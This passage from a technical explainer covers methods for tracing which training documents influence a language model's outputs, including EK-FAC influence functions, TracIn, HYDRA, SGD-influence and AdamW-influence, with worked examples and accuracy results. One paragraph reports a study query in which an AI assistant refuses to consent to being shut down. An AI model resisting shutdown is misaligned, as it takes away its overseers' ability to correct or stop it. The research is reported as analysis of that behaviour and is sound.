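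Steps 1 to 4 run once per model, and step 5 runs once per query. LiSSA, the usual iterative alternative, often needs thousands of iterations per query, and each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

### A layer with two weights

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and a sample of two tokens. For one token, the inputs are $(2,2)$ and the output gradient is 1. For the other, the inputs are $(1,-1)$ and the output gradient is 3. The two averages are

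$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\frac{1^2+3^2}{2}=5$$

The eigenvectors of $A$ point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. K-FAC would multiply these by 5 to get curvatures of 20 and 5. But the output gradient was large exactly when the inputs pointed along $(1,-1)$. The actual gradients are $(2,2)$ and $(3,-3)$, and their average squares along the two directions are 4 and 9. So the correction changes the sizes of the curvatures and reverses which direction is more sharply curved.

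The damping is a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, or 0.65. Suppose the query's gradient is $(3,1)$, which is 2 times $(1,1)$ plus 1 times $(1,-1)$. Step 5 divides the 2 by 4.65 and the 1 by 9.65, giving 0.430 and 0.104, and converts back to $(0.534,\,0.326)$. Two candidate documents, X and Y, have gradients $(2,2)$ and $(3,-1)$. Leaving out the constant factor $1/N$, their scores are:

| Curvature used | Score of X | Score of Y |
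|---|---|---|
| None (plain dot product) | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| K-FAC | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| EK-FAC | 1.72 | 1.27 |

The plain dot product gives the documents equal scores, K-FAC ranks Y first, and EK-FAC ranks X first. EK-FAC is exact here because its eigenvectors are the true ones. In a larger layer they usually aren't, and step 3 can't correct them.

### Storage and computing time

A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ weights, so its block of the Hessian has $(MP)^2$ entries. EK-FAC stores $M^2+P^2+MP$ numbers, for the two sets of eigenvectors and the corrected eigenvalues. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, at four bytes per number, this comes to:

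| | Numbers | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 67 million | 0.27 gigabytes |
| Its block of the Hessian | 4.5 million billion | 18 petabytes |
| Its EK-FAC factors | 352 million | 1.4 gigabytes |

That is still about five times the size of the layer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated around 70 billion EK-FAC numbers for a model with 7 billion weights and 320 billion for one with 35 billion. To make this manageable, they cut each covariance matrix into two blocks for the smaller model and four for the larger, and ignored everything outside the blocks. They also compressed the query gradients. On GPT-2, with 124 million weights, scores computed with compression and four blocks had a correlation of 0.93 with scores from the full method. Compression alone accounted for more than half of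 the drop from a perfect correlation.

Step 6 takes most of the computing time. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing a gradient for every sequence in the corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. They therefore compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, and scored each candidate against all the queries in a single pass.

### What the calculation needs

Computing EK-FAC influence requires the final weights, the architecture, the loss, the tokenizer and the training data. The loss must be summed over a sequence's tokens, because the shortcut that uses sampled tokens fails if the loss is averaged. The tokenizer matters because splitting the same text into different tokens changes the predictions and gradients. The training data serve both as the sample for estimating curvature and as the candidates for scoring.

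A sample can replace the full corpus if it has the same mix of documents. Ruis and colleagues went through the training batches in order and picked six documents at random from each. They used 100,000 documents to estimate the curvature and scored 5 million, or about 2.5 billion tokens. This method reproduces the real mix, including any repeated documents, but it requires a record of the batches. They could get one because several of them worked at Cohere, which built the models. An outsider can sample at random from a published corpus instead, but also needs to know the proportions if the developer repeated some sources and cut others. A final-weights method therefore still depends on a small part of the training record.

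Chat models are also difficult because their final weights come from pretraining followed by fine-tuning on different data. Ruis and colleagues computed the query gradients on the fine-tuned models but the curvature and document gradients on the base models, which requires both sets of weights. They describe this as assuming that the fine-tuning stage's curvature is the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving that stage out.

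Kronfluence is a public package for computing EK-FAC influence, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it with mostly default settings. Anyone writing their own version should compare it with an existing one. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that KFAC comes in many variants and is hard to test, and they supply test cases. On GPT-2, scores from Ruis and colleagues' own code had a correlation of 0.993 with scores from Kronfluence.

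### How the choices can mislead

Damping is probably the easiest choice to get wrong. If it is too small, step 5 divides by near-zero numbers estimated from a limited sample, so the flattest directions dominate the scores. The ranking then changes when someone repeats steps 1 to 3 on fresh text. Too much damping makes the curvature stop mattering, and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product. In the example above, a damping of 1,000 brings X and Y back to a near tie. The scores may still be useful, since *Under the Influence* (2026) suggests that ignoring curvature is a better choice than it seems, but this much damping defeats the purpose of EK-FAC.

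Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured how much damping can matter. In one test, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of an influence function. They found that the best settings varied between datasets and models, so a value borrowed from another paper may be a bad one. Searching for the best value by retraining would remove the main advantage of influence functions, so they propose a substitute. For a query gradient $q$ and the average outer product $F$ of the training gradients with themselves, they compute

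$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=q^{\top}(F+\lambda I)^{-k}Fq$$

This number lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the damping grows. Wang and colleagues choose the damping that brings the number's average over a set of queries closest to 0.5. In six settings, this choice generally worked much better than no damping and was often close to the best value. None of the six involved a text model or EK-FAC, so the method is a sensible starting point rather than an established rule. The length of training also implies an amount of damping.

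Leaving out layers also biases the results, though less obviously. Grosse and colleagues score only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's weights. They leave out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and accept that this probably misses some influence. Many earlier studies used only the last layer, which is harder to defend because in the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied, influence was on average spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers. When they scored only the upper or lower third, the top documents shared phrases with the query, while the middle third gave documents on the same theme in different words. A list full of verbatim overlaps may therefore indicate missing layers. The effect of omitting attention is harder to see, and the best check is to score a smaller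 model with and without the attention layers.

Filtering the candidates can cause the same symptom. To save time, Grosse and colleagues sometimes kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This can exclude documents that influenced the model through their ideas rather than their wording. It also makes queries hard to compare, because their lists may differ only in which sequences passed the filter. If documents with little word overlap score high in a large, unfiltered random sample, the filter is excluding influential documents. Grosse and colleagues estimated that for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many high-scoring ones as the 10,000 filtered sequences, and they scanned at least 10 million in most of their experiments.

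Even a scan of that size covers only part of the corpus, and a few documents account for much of the influence. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Ruis and colleagues found that, for factual questions in particular, whether the sample includes the most influential documents is partly luck. A document's absence from the list is therefore evidence that it lacked influence only if someone scored it.

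If the curvature sample has the wrong mix of data, the errors can be much larger. Suppose the sample in the two-weight example had missed the second token. The curvature along $(1,-1)$ would then appear to be zero, only the damping would limit the division, and the scores would be 0.95 for X and 10.48 for Y. Directions that the missing data would have constrained look flat, and documents whose gradients point that way get inflated scores. If a single source dominates the lists for unrelated queries, a wrong mix is a likely cause. Estimating the curvature again with different proportions of each source tests this directly, by showing which documents move in the lists.

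Influence functions can also rank a document low because the model has learned it too well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trace this to a factor of $1-p$ in the gradient of the usual loss, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. The gradient therefore shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and measured what share of the documents stating a fact each method ranked at the top. EK-FAC found 70% when one document stated each fact but only 45% when fifty did, and adding documents that imitated the form of the question lowered its performance further. Keyword search did well throughout. If keyword search finds a plain statement of the fact that the influence function ranks low, it is worth checking whether $p$ is already close to 1 for that statement.

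Yu and colleagues recommend removing the factor by computing gradients of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This helps find the documents that state a fact, but the model never trained on that loss, so the score is no longer the derivative of removing the document from training. It may still be the better predictor in practice, as they report for retraining on another benchmark.

### The step to 52 billion parameters

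Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. They report that the largest model previously studied with influence functions was an image model with 300 million weights.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" validated the scores against the proximal Bregman response function. This reference could be computed accurately for small networks trained on tables and images. For the 810-million-weight model, it was approximated with many optimizer steps, and results were averaged over five queries. In every case, EK-FAC agreed with the reference better than plain dot products did and about as well as LiSSA, and it was much faster than LiSSA when there were several queries. This is good evidence that EK-FAC can adequately replace LiSSA, at least up to 810 million weights.

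Another check used six queries containing famous passages, such as part of the Gettysburg Address, so the correct result was known in advance. The top-ranked sequences always contained the same passage as the query. This confirms that the method can find direct copying, though a text search could too.

The most influential sequences changed with model size. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top sequences included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew and a story about a man close to death in a desert. As models grew, English documents also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a query. No single document had much influence. For the eight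 queries plotted, no sequence reached an influence of 1, which would multiply the probability of the model's reply by about 2.7.

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training sentence such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" had a strong influence on a query in the same order. Putting the name first cut the influence sharply, and what remained seemed to come from the name alone. They caution that this result concerns the influence function, and that full training might still let a model generalise across word orders in ways the calculation can't capture.

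None of these experiments involved retraining a model of any size. The comparison with the proximal Bregman response function also stopped at 810 million parameters, so the scores for the 52-billion-parameter model are supported only by extrapolation and by how sensible the documents look. That impression comes from selected examples. Some high-scoring sequences drew almost all their influence from a few tokens and often seemed irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues marked them as spurious and usually left them out, without establishing whether they were errors. The study also analysed only pretrained models, although many of the queries came from a fine-tuned assistant.

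### Which approximation costs the most accuracy

EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix in several steps, and a closer approximation to the Hessian does not necessarily give better scores. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* warned that a closer approximation to $G$ does not guarantee a closer approximation to its inverse. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether better approximations improve the scores, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The networks classified 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each eight pixels wide, and computing the LDS for each setting took 5,000 retraining runs.

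More accurate curvature approximations generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix scored highest, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For an eight-layer network, the table shows each of the four steps' share of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. A negative share means the step slightly improved the score.

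| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton matrix | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Using EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues emphasise the last step, which accounts for the largest share of the error in the matrix itself in most of their settings. EK-FAC avoids that step. Of the remaining loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix causes most after 10 epochs, and the missing curvature between layers causes most after 1,000. The 10-epoch result is more worrying for language models, which often see most of their data only once, but ten passes over a small set of digits are a weak guide to one pass over trillions of tokens.

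These figures are shares of the total loss, so they don't show how large it is. Hong and colleagues discarded the flattest directions instead of using damping, and they didn't test transformers. Every method did worse on deeper networks, which suggests that the methods may also do badly on language models with dozens of layers. ASTRA, a newer solver that uses EK-FAC as a starting point and iterates towards the damped Gauss-Newton result, can recover part of the loss, but the error from replacing the Hessian remains.

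## Computing influence along the training run

Trajectory attribution uses each document's gradient at the weights the model had when it trained on that document. It can therefore distinguish an early copy of a document from a late one, unlike an influence function computed at the final weights. Trajectory methods differ in how they use these gradients, and so in how much of the training run must be saved.

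### TracIn

The least demanding method is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Its ideal form applies to a run that trains on one example at a time. Each time the run trains on the Canberra article, the query's loss changes a little, and the article's score is the sum of the reductions:

$$\sum_{t:\,z_t=z_j}\big[L(z;\theta_t)-L(z;\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

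Added up over all the training examples, these scores equal the total fall in the query's loss from the first step to the last. With batches, there is no obvious way to divide a step's reduction among the examples, so Pruthi and colleagues use an approximation. A small step reduces the query's loss by about the dot product of the query's gradient and the batch gradient, times the learning rate, and each example gets the part that came from its own gradient:

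$$\sum_{t:\,z_j\in\mathcal B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z_j;\theta_t)$$

Here $\mathcal B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. On a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, the approximate changes in loss correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes.

This version still needs the weights at every step. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})^{\top}\nabla L(z_j;\theta_{t_i})$$

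where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the stretch of training before checkpoint $i$. The formula assumes that the learning rate is constant within each stretch and that the run visits every example once per stretch, so the batch order drops out. Even the learning rates may be dispensable, since weighting all checkpoints equally gave Pruthi and colleagues similar results when they looked for mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs.

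The formula assumes that training visits each document once between consecutive checkpoints, which is false for a language model that trains on most documents only once. With ten checkpoints, the formula adds up ten gradient products for a document that contributed to a single update. Pruthi and colleagues suggest another interpretation that fits this case better, in which the score approximates the influence the document would have had if the run had visited it at every checkpoint.

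The choice of checkpoints also matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, rather than from the very beginning, when it fluctuates, or after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. On the digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint.

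### Why TracIn is only loosely linked to removal

In a simple example, a model's prediction is its single weight, and its loss is half the squared error. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the model trains on three copies of the number 4, one per step. The weight moves to 2, then 3, then 3.5. If the query is also the number 4, its loss falls from 8 to 2, then 0.5, then 0.125. The ideal TracIn scores of the three copies are these decreases in loss, which are 6, 1.5 and 0.375.

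If we repeat the run without one of the copies, the weight ends at 3 and the query's loss at 0.5, whichever copy is missing, so the effect of removal is 0.375 for each. TracIn gives the first copy a score sixteen times as high as the third because the first step reduced the loss most. It does not account for how much more the later copies would have reduced the loss if the first had been absent.

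Pruthi and colleagues see this as a strength, because removing one copy at a time can miss what the copies contributed together. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) likewise describes TracIn as assigning contributions by the actual work done during training. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) distinguishes TracIn from methods that define influence by changing the training set. TracIn is a reasonable way to divide credit for what a model learned, but its scores can be far off as estimates of how the model would behave without a document, as in this example.

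TracIn's best-known success is also weak evidence about the effect of removing training examples. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10 photographs wrong labels, then ranked all the photographs by each one's influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Because the query and the training example are the same in this test, TracIn's score is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. A method can therefore do well by finding examples with large gradients, which wrong labels tend to produce.

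### Following a push to the end of training

To estimate removal, a method has to work out how much of an example's push on the weights survives the rest of training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, start from the full calculation and leave out the curvature. For ordinary gradient descent, the result is

$$\nabla L(z;\theta_T)^{\top}\sum_{s:\,z_j\in\mathcal B_s}\frac{\eta_s}{B}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta_k\gamma)\Big]\nabla L(z_j;\theta_s)$$

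where $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay. TracIn uses the query's gradient from the time of each step, but HYDRA uses the query's gradient at the final weights. HYDRA also shrinks older pushes a little at every later step, because weight decay does so in training. A second version covers momentum, where the optimizer follows a running average of past gradients.

Tracking 20,000 images for one epoch took Chen and colleagues about 49 hours with curvature and about three minutes without it. They prove that the error from leaving out curvature stays bounded under certain conditions, but the bound is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, so it is loose when the decay is weak.

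On 500 pictures of clothing, HYDRA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.986 with those of the full calculation, compared with 0.820 for influence functions, so curvature mattered little in that small network. This doesn't show that HYDRA predicts retraining, because the full calculation was also an estimate, which HYDRA was designed to approximate.

HYDRA also needs a lot of memory because it stores a vector as large as the model for each example it tracks. For a model with a billion weights, tracking a thousand documents would need about 4 terabytes. Someone has to choose those documents before training starts, or replay the run later.

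SGD-influence keeps the curvature. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, define influence as the change in the final weights when the run skips an example and keeps everything else the same. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the plain training rule that takes one step per batch. For an example in the batch at step $s$, they estimate the effect on the query as

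$$\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla L(z;\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla L(z_j;\theta_s)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $k$, and later steps stand further to the left in the product. If the example appears several times, its score is the sum over those steps.

To avoid multiplying these enormous matrices, the algorithm sets a vector $u$ to the query's gradient at the final weights and works from the last training step to the first. At each step, it scores every example in the batch as $\eta_k/B$ times the dot product of $u$ and the example's gradient. It then replaces $u$ with $u-\eta_kH_ku$, which doesn't require storing $H_k$. One pass backwards through the run scores the entire training set for one query.

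The table gives the scores for the three copies of the number 4. It includes scores from the final-weights influence function, which divides by the curvature, 1, and by the number of examples, 3.

| Copy | TracIn (step by step) | HYDRA | SGD-influence | Final-weights influence | Measured effect of skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.375 |
| Second | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.375 |
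| Third | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.375 |

SGD-influence computes the change in the weight exactly. Its remaining error comes from approximating the query's loss as linear. The final-weights influence function is too low by a factor of 4.5, but it correctly gives the copies equal scores, while TracIn and HYDRA rank them by when they appeared. So a method that uses more of the training run can still rank examples less accurately.

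Hara and colleagues compared SGD-influence estimates with the measured effects of skipping each of 200 training examples. They scored agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. In logistic regression, SGD-influence scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets, and an influence function scored between 0.70 and 0.85. In networks with two layers of eight units, SGD-influence scored 0.75 on census data, 0.45 on newsgroup posts and 0.45 on handwritten digits, while the influence function scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27. SGD-influence did better in every case, but 0.45 is a modest score for a tiny network with a complete record of its training.

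That record contains the weights, batch and learning rate for every step. For a model with a billion weights, each copy of the weights takes about 4 gigabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would fill 400 terabytes. To save space, Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last epoch, and the scores were about as useful for finding harmful training images. But their main test favored this shortcut, because they left out the suspect images only in the last epoch of retraining. Bae and colleagues point out that a method that covers only the last epoch can't estimate the effect of removing data at the beginning of training. Their method, SOURCE, covers the whole run with a few checkpoints by treating each stretch between them as uniform.

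### Data value embedding

SGD-influence needs a new pass through the run for every query. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, avoid this by calculating the part of the formula that doesn't involve the query once for each training example and saving the result. This data value embedding is the example's estimated effect on the final weights:

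$$e_s(z_j)=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla L(z_j;\theta_s)$$

The score for any later query is then the dot product of this vector and the query's gradient.

To make the product affordable, Wang and colleagues approximate each $H_k$ by averaging the outer products of the batch's own gradients. The whole product then becomes $I-M_s$, where $M_s$ is a running sum. The algorithm starts with $M=0$ at the last step and works backwards:

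1. For every example in the step's batch, compute $e_s(z_j)=\frac{\eta_s}{B}(I-M_s)\nabla L(z_j;\theta_s)$.
2. Add the outer product of each example's embedding and its gradient to the running sum, which gives $M_{s-1}=M_s+\sum_{z'\in\mathcal B_s}e_s(z')\nabla L(z';\theta_s)^{\top}$.
3. Move to the previous step.

If later batches contain documents with gradients similar to the Canberra article's, the running sum $M_s$ is large in that direction and the article's embedding shrinks. TracIn lacks this adjustment. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing, which keeps more of its influence if few later texts cover the subject.

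A weakness of the curvature approximation is that it uses the gradients of the real next tokens, whereas EK-FAC samples tokens from the model's predictions to get the Gauss-Newton matrix. The two curvature estimates can differ a lot early in training, when the model's predictions are poor.

The gradients also take up too much space to save in full, so Wang and colleagues store each layer's inputs and output gradients separately and compress both with random projections. They ignore interactions between layers, as EK-FAC does. They tested the method on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The stored vectors took up 171 gigabytes, almost the same as for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions. At the same compression, one pass through the whole Pile would need about 17 terabytes. After training, the method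 processed 668 examples per second on one processor, compared with 42 for LoGRA.

That comparison is fair only if someone saved the gradients during training. LoGRA computes every gradient at the final weights, which takes about as much compute as another epoch, but it works on any finished model whose training data are available. Data value embedding collects the gradients while the model trains, with almost no extra compute, but using it on a model whose gradients weren't saved requires repeating the run.

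Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small digit classifier trained with plain SGD. Its scores correlated strongly with the measured effects of skipping examples, while scores from influence functions correlated very weakly with them. Influence functions also gave an example the same score whether the experiment removed it from only the last epoch or from all three.

The theoretical guarantee is less reassuring, because the bound that Hara and colleagues proved for neural networks grows rapidly with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues proved one that doesn't grow, but they assume that the curvature falls over time and that the learning rate at step $t$ of a $T$-step run is $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ for some constant $C$. Under that schedule, the learning rates add up to at most $2C$, however long the run is. Their bound therefore doesn't apply when a developer trains longer at the same learning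 rate.

### Three sources of error

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of these methods into three categories:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. A log of the run is enough to get the batches, data order and learning rates right, but the optimizer is harder.
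- Algorithm errors come from approximations, chiefly the assumption that the final weights respond to an omission in a straight line.
- System errors come from rounding and from processors that don't give identical results every time. They also affect actual retraining, and they were small in the experiments.

The largest configuration error comes from assuming plain SGD, since developers train almost all modern language models with AdamW. This optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ for the gradient $g$ and $v$ for its square:

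$$m_t=(1-\beta_1)\,g_t+\beta_1m_{t-1},\qquad v_t=(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2+\beta_2v_{t-1}$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\gamma)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The averages carry an example's gradient into later steps. Because of the division, the size of a step is not proportional to the gradient.

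Suppose that at the first step the batch gradient for one weight is 0.02, and half of it comes from the Canberra article. Under plain SGD, leaving out the article would halve the step. Under AdamW, the first step divides the gradient by its own size, so the weight moves by one learning rate with or without the article. Leaving it out still changes both running averages, which affect later steps. An SGD formula would therefore get the first step wrong and miss the effect of the averages on later ones.

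### AdamW-influence

The corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks how an omission changes the weights and both averages together. It first reduces the batch gradient at the step in question by the omitted example's share. With dots for the resulting rates of change, the later steps follow

$$q_t=H_t\dot\theta_t,\qquad \dot m_t=(1-\beta_1)\,q_t+\beta_1\dot m_{t-1},\qquad \dot v_t=2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot q_t+\beta_2\dot v_{t-1}$$

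$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\gamma)\,\dot\theta_t+\eta_t\big(S_t\dot{\hat v}_t-D_t\dot{\hat m}_t\big)$$

where $q_t$ is the resulting change in the batch gradient, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $D_t$ and $S_t$ give the sensitivity of each weight's step to the two averages. Like data value embedding, the algorithm works backwards and produces a vector for each example. It takes about three times as much computation and working memory.

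Random projections no longer work, because they mix the weights and AdamW scales each weight's update separately. Deng and colleagues therefore run the calculation on random subsets of the weights. For language models, they average the scores from ten subsets.

The correction also adds to the records someone has to keep:

| Method | Weights or gradients | Learning rates | Batch order | Optimizer records |
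|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | A few checkpoints | One per checkpoint | Not needed | None |
| HYDRA | Gradients of the tracked examples whenever they appear | Every step | Needed | Momentum and weight-decay settings |
| SGD-influence | Weights at every step | Every step | Needed | None |
| Data value embedding | Compressed gradient of every example at every step | Every step | Needed | None |
| AdamW-influence | Gradients of every example at every step, for a subset of weights | Every step | Needed | Both averages at every step, and the optimizer's settings |

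To test the correction, Deng and colleagues trained models with AdamW, skipped one example at one step, and reran the rest of training. They did this for 50 examples per language model and computed the rank correlation between the measured and estimated effects, averaged over 256 queries. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on 512 short blocks of Wikipedia text and trained Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, on 512 instructions with answers. The SGD column uses the efficient algorithm from data value embedding.

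| Model | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the formula that matches the training optimizer raised the correlation by at least 70% in every row. A reverse test shows that the gain comes from this match. When Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with plain SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula scored 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

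*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) values examples by their effect on the loss during a single run. Its scores correlated with reference values at 0.999 when it used a formula that matched Adam, and at 0.843 when it used the formula for SGD. The paper also estimated the value of examples by retraining, and found almost no correlation (about 0.06) between the values for models trained with SGD and those for models trained with Adam. Noise in the estimates may explain part of this, but the result suggests that which data matter depends on the optimizer. A final-weights influence function can't capture this directly because it has no term for the optimizer.

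### Learning rate and remaining steps

Even with the right optimizer, AdamW-influence scored only 0.276 on Llama at the highest learning rate. Deng and colleagues found that most of the remaining error in a small digit classifier came from the straight-line approximation. The method measures curvature at the weights the original run passed through, but a run without the example passes through slightly different weights, where the curvature is different. If $e_t$ is the error in the estimated shift at step $t$, then

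$$e_{t+1}=(I-A_t)\,e_t-r_t$$

where $A_t$ describes how the optimizer's step responds to a change in the weights, and $r_t$ is the new error from that step. The new error is proportional to the learning rate and to terms that grow with the square of the shift. A higher learning rate therefore adds more error at each step, and an example from early in training has more steps over which the errors can accumulate.

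On GPT-2, lengthening the run reduced the correlation much more at the higher learning rate. With blocks of 256 tokens and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, doubling the training data lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96 and cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At $10^{-5}$, the same change lowered the correlation only from 0.810 to 0.785. On the digit classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained, even at the highest of the three learning rates in that test.

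High scores can also come from runs in which the model hardly changes. For a digit classifier trained for 78 steps, the correlation was 0.948 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 0.205 at $10^{-3}$ and 0.043 at $10^{-2}$. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step at most, so the best result came from a network whose weights moved by less than about 0.0001. The Llama run also trained the model very lightly. It took 64 steps, with 512 examples in batches of eight, but the warm-up was set to 100 steps, so the learning rate was still rising when training ended.

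None of these accuracy tests ran for more than 96 steps, and pretraining a language model takes many thousands. Access to the full training record is therefore not enough reason to assume that a trajectory score for a document from early in pretraining is accurate.

Deng and colleagues derive a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. In two small networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. An auditor could use it to decide which scores to distrust, although nobody has shown that it works on a language model.

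The accumulating error also affects practical uses. Deng and colleagues chose training data for Llama by estimating how much each candidate would help $K$ steps later. Looking two steps ahead during training gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 1.886 on the test questions. Choosing the data in advance from a completed run gave 1.957, and using TracIn in the same way gave 2.152. Choosing during training also adapts to the current model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error. But on handwritten digits, the best $K$ rose from 5 to 10 to 25 as the learning rate fell from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$, as the error analysis predicts.

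### When the two families disagree

A trajectory score can be an unreliable reference for judging a final-weights influence function. In the Llama result, AdamW-influence had a rank correlation of 0.276 with the measured effects of skipping examples. A method that reproduced those effects perfectly would therefore also have had a correlation of only 0.276 with AdamW-influence, and anyone using the trajectory scores as the reference would have rejected it.

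So when the two families estimate the same effect but disagree, either may be wrong, and only a comparison with retraining can show which estimate is better. Disagreement is more informative after a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate, if the trajectory method matches the optimizer and both methods estimate the same effect. In the GPT-2 runs that came closest to these conditions, AdamW-influence reached correlations of about 0.8, so a final-weights score that contradicted it would probably be the less accurate one.

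## Working out when the two formulas agree

Bae and colleagues derived SOURCE by starting from unrolled differentiation, the calculation behind SGD-influence, and simplifying it until it resembled an influence function. Their simplifications show what information the training run provides beyond the final weights, and how much of it someone can recover without checkpoints.

### From every step to a few segments

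In SGD-influence, leaving out an example at step $k$ shifts the weights by $\eta_kg_k/B$, where $g_k$ is its gradient, and each later step $l$ multiplies the shift by $I-\eta_lH_l$. Bae and colleagues add up the shifts from all the example's appearances and average the total over the random choice of batches. They then simplify the result:

1. Divide the run into segments, such as separate training stages or the early, middle and late parts of one stage.
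2. Within each segment, replace the learning rate, the Hessian and the example's gradient with their averages $\eta$, $H$ and $g$.
3. Treat the Hessians and gradients at different steps as statistically independent. This isn't strictly true, because the weights at one step are close to the weights at the next.
4. Replace the example's actual appearances with the expected number per step, $B/N$.

For a run with one segment of $K$ steps, what remains is a geometric series:

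$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\eta\,(I-\eta H)^i g=\frac{1}{N}\big[I-(I-\eta H)^K\big]H^{-1}g\approx\frac{1}{N}\big(I-e^{-\eta KH}\big)H^{-1}g$$

As with an influence function, the dot product of this shift with the query's gradient at the final weights gives the score.

The formula acts separately on each eigenvector of $H$. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, it multiplies the example's average gradient by

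$$F(\sigma)=\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

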